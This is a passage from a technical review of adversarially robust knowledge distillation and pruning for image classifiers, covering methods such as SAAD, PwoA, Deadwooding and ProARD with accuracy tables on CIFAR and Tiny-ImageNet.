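Across all 15 teachers, the share of transferable images correlates with the student's average robust accuracy at about 0.94. But the share depends on the student's attacks as well as on the teacher, and changing only how the student trains can raise it, so it may partly be a result of successful distillation.

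Lee and Chung tested this more directly by changing the teacher's confidence. They mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into the outputs of a good teacher, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table. The more they added, the more the student's adversarial variance and overfitting increased.

In another experiment, a student trained on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, with the WideResNet-94-16 as teacher, and then continued with either all of them or a subset. Its final robust accuracy was 44.00% with the 4,839 transferable images, 43.05% with the other 45,161, and 44.42% with all of them. The non-transferable images were therefore much less useful per image, but discarding them didn't improve robust accuracy.

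### SAAD: giving uncertain images more weight

Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but gives the transferable ones more weight. Checking the definition would mean attacking the large teacher for each image, so SAAD uses the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image instead:

w = H( T(x_S) ) = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the teacher is certain and reaches log 10, or about 2.3, when it gives ten classes equal probability. For the cat image, the cautious teacher's entropy is 0.85 and the confident teacher's is 0.22. An image with the cautious teacher's output therefore counts almost four times as much as one with the confident teacher's output.

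Entropy is only a rough substitute for transferability. If you pick one transferable and one non-transferable image at random, the transferable one has the higher entropy about 77% of the time. A teacher can still be right when its entropy is high. Two teachers that Lee and Chung checked were each more than 94% accurate even on the 20% of attacked images with the highest entropy.

SAAD multiplies the combined loss of AdaAD and IGDM by these weights and averages the student's parameters over the later epochs. The table compares SAAD's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of TRADES and of AdaAD plus IGDM, the strongest earlier method in these tests. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes.

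| Data set, student and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | AdaAD plus IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, WideResNet-94-16 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, WideResNet-94-16 | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, WideResNet-70-16 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

Some of SAAD's gain comes from weight averaging, which the other methods in the table did not use. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher that has 63.38% robust accuracy, SAAD led AdaAD plus IGDM by 5.6 points, but the lead was 2.2 points when both used averaging.

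SAAD's weighting makes almost no difference when the teacher is suitable. A WideResNet-34-20 teacher with 57.71% robust accuracy produced a student with 52.69% using SAAD and 52.55% without it. Choosing a better teacher also helps more than SAAD does. Plain ARD with the 56.94% WideResNet-34-10 teacher reached 50.82%, slightly more than SAAD reached with the most robust teacher, and AdaAD plus IGDM reached 53.45%.

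SAAD is faster than AdaAD because it computes the teacher's gradient once per batch and assumes the output changes linearly from there. At the speeds reported for one graphics card, 200 epochs would take about 41 hours, compared with 163 for AdaAD and 11 for ARD. The weighting itself takes almost no computation, so it can also be added to ARD.

### Images that small networks never learn robustly

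Transferability describes when distillation fails, but not why a confident label does harm when it is usually correct. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for the answer in particular training images. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods (PGD training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers) and ten random seeds per method. They used each network from the epoch with its best robust test accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. They call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

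| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of training set | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

(The WideResNet-34-10 figures are identical in the paper's results for CIFAR-100, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.)

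Most of the images that every ResNet-18 gets wrong are classified correctly by at least some WideResNets, which suggests that the images aren't simply corrupt or mislabelled. Lee and Chung attribute the difference to capacity. Memorisation could also contribute, because a large network may have memorised more of its training images by the time its test accuracy peaks.

The set also depends on the attacker's budget. For ResNet-18, it grows from 38 images at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

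Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images, then trained the network with PGD. By the end of training, it had fitted nearly all of the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy had risen and fallen just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely reduced robust test accuracy. So with hard labels, a ResNet-18 seems to learn nothing from its unlearnable images that helps it on new images.

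Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about hard images in adversarial training without a teacher. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributed robust overfitting to fitting these images and found that successful remedies all avoid this in some way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed the hardest CIFAR-10 images after 100 epochs. This raised robust accuracy by more than the same change raised clean accuracy in ordinary training.

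### How confident labels lead to memorised noise

Melis and colleagues showed that in distillation, the gradient for each class is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 on an attacked image that it can't learn robustly. If the teacher's probability is 0.95, the gradient is −0.55, which pushes the student's probability up strongly. If the teacher's probability is 0.45, the gradient is −0.05, and the push is one eleventh as strong.

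The confident teacher also keeps changing the student's scores for longer. With two classes, the gap between those scores has to grow by 3.35 to match a probability of 0.95, but only by 0.20 to match 0.45. If the student has no robust feature that identifies the image, it can produce the larger change only by fitting details unique to that image.

Lee and Chung formalized this in a theorem about a two-layer network with two classes. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal of strength α, and the others contain random noise of size σ. The signal is a feature u in most training examples and a different feature v in a few. Both features are robust, but the student can't detect v because its weights in that direction are fixed at zero. Both teachers are robust and confident on examples with u. The "bad" teacher can detect v and is also confident on examples with v, while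 the "good" teacher can't detect v and gives each class a probability of one half on those examples.

With either teacher, the student learns u first. Nearly every example contributes to learning u, but each noise pattern occurs in only one of the N examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, memorising a noise pattern takes longer by a factor of

N · ( α / (σ·√d) )³

where d is the dimension of a patch. Once the student knows u, the gradients from those examples fade. On the v examples its probability is still about one half. The good teacher asks for exactly that, so there is almost nothing left to learn. The bad teacher asks for nearly 1, and the gradient stays near −0.5 until the student has found something else in the example to fit, which can only be the noise.

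An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new inputs. To respond to a noise patch with a value of 1, the student's weights must be roughly the patch divided by its squared length, σ²·d. If the attacker then shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the response is about 0.8·ε/σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. When ε is 5σ, this is 4. The student in this model cubes its responses, so the attack has 64 times the effect of the memorised patch and can outweigh u.

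Lee and Chung proved that the student's robust error on new u examples is close to zero with the good teacher, while with the bad teacher it is at least about one half, which is no better than guessing. Training on hard labels does as badly as the bad teacher whenever there are v examples, and succeeds when there are none.

Real networks lose robustness in a similar way. When ResNet-18 overfitted during PGD training, it lost its robustness on about 10% of the test images, but it still classified more than 95% of those images correctly without an attack. It had kept the features that identify the objects, but attacks could change its predictions more easily.

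### Where the theory stops

The theorem's assumptions are far from real training conditions. The theorem requires the dimension d to be larger than the square of the number of training examples N. For 50,000 images, N² is 2.5 billion, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The theorem also allows at most about log d unlearnable examples, which is about 8 for d = 3,072, but the measured sets contain thousands. These conditions may be stricter than necessary, since a simulation with 200 examples and 100 dimensions behaved as predicted despite violating the first one.

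In the model, the attacks used for training can only weaken the signal. Real PGD training would also attack the memorised noise, making the student rely on it less. This may be one reason real students lose several points of robust accuracy instead of all of it.

The assumption I would question most is not mathematical.

The model assumes that the student cannot learn v, as if its architecture ruled the feature out. But the ResNet-18 teacher with 55.54% robust accuracy has the same architecture as its student and still taught it badly. In Lee and Chung's own experiments, when a ResNet-18 learned from an earlier ResNet-18, a teacher saved at its best epoch reduced overfitting, while the same teacher saved at the end of training increased it. What a student can learn robustly must therefore depend on its training as well as its size, and a teacher's misplaced confidence can come from its own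 overfitting.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student can't learn. Training 60 networks to find those images would be impractical, so Lee and Chung use a single reference network. They train it with PGD, keep the version from its best epoch, and list the training images it misclassifies under attack. Each candidate teacher then classifies attacked versions of these images, and the one whose predictions have the highest average entropy should be the best choice.

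Across 19 published teachers, the correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether the reference network came from PGD training or TRADES. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict the student's.

In a closer comparison, they used five methods to distill two of these teachers into students. The first teacher was a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% robust accuracy and an entropy of 0.059, or roughly 99% confidence. The second was a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% robust accuracy and an entropy of 1.882, about the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 46% and divides the rest evenly. The table shows averages over the five methods.

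| Student's result | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| AutoAttack, end of training | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| 20-step PGD, end of training | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| 20-step PGD, best epoch | 49.69% | 55.50% |

The gap under PGD is 12.5 points at the end of training but 5.8 at the best epoch. Early stopping would therefore remove more than half of this gap, so choosing the teacher carefully helps less if training already stops early.

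The choice of teacher also matters less when the attacker is weaker. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students trained with four different teachers ranged from 41.85% to 55.47% and rose with the teacher's entropy. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, it ranged only from 79.46% to 81.42%, and the student of the highest-entropy teacher came second.

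Entropy can't be the only criterion, because a network that guesses at random has the highest entropy. Lee and Chung considered only teachers that were already more robust than the student could become through PGD training or TRADES. Many of the 19 teachers also share architectures or training methods, so they provide fewer than 19 independent tests.

Someone who has only one teacher available could try to adapt it to the student. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, first distil a student in the usual way, then freeze it and retrain the teacher with the loss

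KL( S(x) ‖ T(x_adv) ) + λ · KL( S(x_inv) ‖ T(x) )

Here x_adv is the altered image on which the teacher's answer differs most from the student's answer on the original image, and x_inv is an image altered to make the student's answer more accurate. The student then resumes training with the revised teacher. Li and colleagues report better robustness in most of their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of Tiny-ImageNet. The first term may also make the teacher less confident about images on which the student is unsure, which is desirable under Lee and Chung's theory.

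## Pruning and distillation combined and compared at equal size

A pruned network has to relearn some of what it lost, and distillation is one way to do this. The dense network is the teacher and its pruned copy is the student, so the student starts with some of the teacher's weights instead of random ones.

### PwoA: pruning without attacks

HYDRA, HARP and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues attack every batch of images during both pruning and fine-tuning. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, left the attacks out. Their method, PwoA, uses only clean images, so someone without much computing power could download a published robust network and prune it. With a fixed sparsity in every layer, the pruned copy S learns from the dense network T by minimising

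λ · τ² · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) ) + λ₁ · Σ HSIC( x, Zₗ ) − λ₂ · Σ HSIC( y, Zₗ )

Here Zₗ is the output of layer l, the sums run over all layers, and the temperature τ is 30. At this high temperature, the first term is close to the squared difference between the two networks' scores, so the copy has to reproduce the teacher's scores for every class, not just its predicted class.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For two single numbers, its simplest form is the square of their covariance. If an input is +1 or −1 equally often, a unit that outputs half of it has an HSIC of 0.25 with the input, and a unit that outputs a tenth of it has an HSIC of 0.01. Lowering the HSIC between the image and the layers makes the layers respond less to changes in pixels, including an attacker's. Raising the HSIC between the layers and the label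 y keeps their outputs from becoming independent of the image.

PwoA runs ADMM on this loss for 50 epochs and then fine-tunes the remaining weights for 100 epochs. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34-10, which had 52.61% before pruning.

| Method | 75% sparsity | 87.5% sparsity | 93.75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, clean images | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
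| Distillation term only, clean images | 48.26% | 44.87% | 42.01% |
| PwoA, clean images | 49.03% | 46.09% | 43.33% |
| PwoA, 20% attacked images | 51.07% | 50.07% | 48.44% |
| HYDRA, 20% attacked images | 48.09% | 48.09% | 47.74% |

The soft labels preserve nearly all of the robustness, and the HSIC terms add about a percentage point. Adding true labels to PwoA's loss destroys that robustness. When Jian and colleagues did so at full weight on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.92% to 78.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.44% to 0.08%.

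On CIFAR-100, pruning the WideResNet to 75% sparsity with PwoA took 9.3 hours on one graphics card without attacks and 17.0 hours when 20% of the images were attacked. HYDRA and the ADMM method never matched the robustness of attack-free PwoA on CIFAR-100, and where they did match it, they needed four to seven times as long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HYDRA, which fine-tuned with TRADES although the WideResNet had been trained with a different method. HYDRA did better on networks originally trained with TRADES.

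Jian and colleagues tested their method only up to 93.75% sparsity. Piras and colleagues benchmarked it at 99%, where its ResNet-18 was ten points less robust than HYDRA's but had higher clean accuracy (76.33% compared with 72.21%).

Goldblum and colleagues saw the same pattern in students distilled on clean images, whose outputs were free to vary between those images. At moderate sparsity, the weights that PwoA keeps probably preserve much of the teacher's behaviour between images. At 99% sparsity, little of that behaviour remains, and PwoA has no attacked images to help rebuild it. The table supports this explanation, since adding attacked images gained 2.0 points at 75% sparsity and 5.1 at 93.75%. Pruning every layer equally can't explain the gap between PwoA and HYDRA, because both do it.

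### Deadwooding

Kaur, Fioretto and Salekin (2022), in *Deadwooding*, use attacks only in fine-tuning. During pruning, the loss has three parts: the ordinary classification loss, a penalty for exceeding the target size, and a stand-in for robustness,

1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.185, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 0.66. After each epoch, the method raises the weights of the two penalties in proportion to how far the network still is from meeting them. The target applies to the whole network, so the layers can differ in sparsity.

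Confidence is an imperfect stand-in for distance from the decision boundary, because scaling up a network's scores makes it more confident without moving the boundary.

The fine-tuning loss combines soft labels from the dense network with the true labels on clean and attacked images. The attacks take one gradient-sign step with varying budgets, and training with them takes about a third as long as PGD training.

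Kaur and colleagues report that pruning 90% of a VGG-16's weights with Deadwooding raised its robust accuracy under PGD from 51.9% to 59.68%, and that pruning 99% raised it to 53.1%. At 99%, they also list 60.45% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stricter test, so with the same budget and test images it should give a lower figure than PGD. Their figures for HYDRA have the same problem, at 41.7% under PGD and 56.66% under AutoAttack. The settings of the two tests probably differed. Until someone repeats the tests, I would not count Deadwooding as evidence that pruning can raise robustness.

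### One network for many devices

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025), a newer combination of pruning and distillation, removes channels and layers instead of single weights. It first trains one large network with TRADES, then uses RSLAD's loss to distill that network into the smaller ones inside it, which share its weights. Engineers can cut out the smaller networks without retraining them.

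When the small networks were drawn at random from the start, even the most accurate one was about 13 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 on clean images. ProARD therefore varies only the layers' width at first (or the filter size in a MobileNet), then also the depth, and finally the width inside each block. A small predictor trained on 2,000 of the resulting networks helps find a good one for a given number of operations.

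Mousavi and colleagues report that producing models for 50 different devices with their method takes a sixtieth of the computation needed to distill 50 students. At that ratio, the whole 660-epoch procedure would take less computation than distilling a single student, so the saving is probably overstated.

The same study is one of the few to compare several ways to shrink a robust model under one protocol. The table lists clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD.

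| Route | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | MobileNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 84.7% / 52.6% | 80.0% / 48.6% | 54.6% / 25.8% | 53.4% / 27.2% |
| RSLAD, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 86.0% / 52.6% | 81.2% / 50.5% | 55.3% / 26.5% | 54.9% / 28.7% |
| ProARD, cut from a larger network | 87.0% / 54.2% | 80.6% / 50.9% | 60.1% / 25.9% | 55.3% / 27.8% |

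Distillation improves the MobileNet's robustness by 1.5 to 1.9 points and the ResNet-50's by less than one point. The networks from ProARD are more robust than the distilled ones on CIFAR-10 and less robust on CIFAR-100, and they are larger. ProARD's MobileNet for CIFAR-10 has 5.3 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for the distilled one, although both use the same number of operations.

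*Two is Better than One* combines pruning with an ensemble instead of a teacher. It prunes one network using four importance scores and looks for sub-models that fail on different images. If an attack fools a random sub-model 50% of the time and both of two random sub-models 40% of the time, the diversity score is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. A device runs extra sub-models only when an image needs them, but it has to store them all, so a fair comparison must count all their weights.

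### Two million weights, several routes

The most common methods can be compared only by using results from different papers. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks with one to three million remaining weights and their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Method | Remaining weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES, no teacher | 2.3 million | 46.51% |
| MobileNetV2 | Distilled with CGARD | 2.3 million | 50.86% |
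| ResNet-18, single weights removed | FlyingBird | 2.2 million | 47.55% |
| ResNet-18, single weights removed | HARP with S2AP | 1.1 million | 50.34% |
| WideResNet-34-10, single weights removed | PwoA, 20% attacked images | 2.9 million | 48.44% |
| ResNet-18, filters removed | TwinRep | 2.8 million | 45.21% |

HARP's pruned ResNet-18 has half as many weights as the MobileNetV2 that Li and colleagues distilled, and is about as robust. But the distilled network is dense, so ordinary software can run it at full speed. Removing filters also gives a dense network, but TwinRep's is more than five points less robust than the distilled one. Distillation therefore looks like the better choice for a device that doesn't support sparse networks.

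These comparisons are rough because the MobileNetV2's teacher had 54.33% robust accuracy while the dense WideResNet had 52.61%, and the training recipes differ. In earlier experiments, changing only the recipe moved HARP's result by about four points, which is as large as the difference between most rows of the table.

Jian and colleagues tested pruning more closely by training narrower WideResNets with as many weights as the pruned ones. At 93.75% sparsity, the PwoA network was 10.47 points more robust than the narrow one, which puts the narrow network at about 33%. MobileNetV2 reaches 45% with PGD training and fewer weights, so the narrow network was probably a weak baseline.

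More training data can help as much as a teacher. One of the published teachers in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* is a ResNet-18 trained on additional synthetic images, with 55.54% robust accuracy. The best ResNet-18 that Huang, Chen and colleagues distilled with AdaAD reached 54.23%. It is less clear how much extra data would help MobileNetV2, because the smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments had 6 million parameters. The two approaches can also be combined, since a teacher can label synthetic images.

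### Robustness by class

An average can hide large differences between classes, even in an uncompressed model. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 misclassified 82.4% of attacked cat images but 34.3% of attacked car images. With ordinary training, error on clean images was similar for all classes.

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2023) reports that distillation can widen the gap in robust accuracy between classes. A ResNet-18 trained with ARD kept 93% of its teacher's robust accuracy on cars but only 73% on cats. Among students of different sizes, the smaller ones had larger differences between classes.

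The next table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy on the worst class.

| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.13% / 17.40% | 46.10% / 12.40% |
| TRADES | 49.01% / 21.20% | 47.39% / 20.50% |
| ARD | 49.05% / 16.90% | 48.20% / 18.60% |
| RSLAD | 51.18% / 20.90% | 49.93% / 19.60% |
| ARD with class weights | 49.13% / 29.20% | 48.03% / 24.00% |
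| RSLAD with class weights | 51.23% / 25.10% | 50.22% / 26.30% |

RSLAD beats TRADES by more than two points on average but is slightly behind on the worst class. Distillation on its own therefore brings no benefit here if the worst class matters most, as it might for a car that has to recognise pedestrians.

The last two rows show a remedy. Yue and colleagues count how many PGD steps it takes to fool the student on each image and average this over each class. They weight each class in the loss in proportion to 1/κ^β, where κ is the class's average and β controls how much the weights differ between classes. With β = 1, a class that takes four steps on average counts twice as much as one that takes eight. For ResNet-18 with ARD, this raised the worst class's score by 12.3 points without lowering the average across classes.

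*Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) changes the soft labels instead, giving each class its own temperature. *FERD* (2025) found that it could be much easier for an attacker to shift a student's predictions from one class to a particular other class than to the rest.

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget can also be misleading. Among the pruned networks whose curves Piras and colleagues compared, HARP's were the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA's at large ones. FlyingBird's were usually the most robust only in a narrow range around 8/255.

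### Vision-language and language models

Some researchers have applied adversarial distillation to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. CLIP can recognise classes it was not specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. A compressed version would need to keep this ability as well as its robustness.

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that transferring robustness from one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, to another, ViT-B/32, substantially damaged the second model's zero-shot performance. The paper proposes starting with a low learning rate to preserve what the model has already learned. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/32 needs much less computation because it divides an image into a quarter as many patches. The experiment is therefore more relevant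 to making models faster than to making them smaller.

A second teacher may improve accuracy. *MMT-ARD* (2025) adds a teacher for clean images. Robust accuracy under weak attacks rose from 45.02% to 49.34%, and zero-shot accuracy rose by 3.5 points. In the experiments on small image classifiers, a second teacher mainly improved clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a loss like ARD's, with a teacher trained only on clean images. The student is a complete CLIP model that learns only new prompts, so distillation makes it more robust but no smaller. The basic distillation loss therefore works for both image classifiers and CLIP, but these three studies don't test whether a model stays robust after a large cut in parameters.

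Howe and colleagues compared language models of different sizes that were trained separately. The smaller models were less robust to new kinds of attack, so this robustness would be the first thing to check in a pruned or distilled language model.
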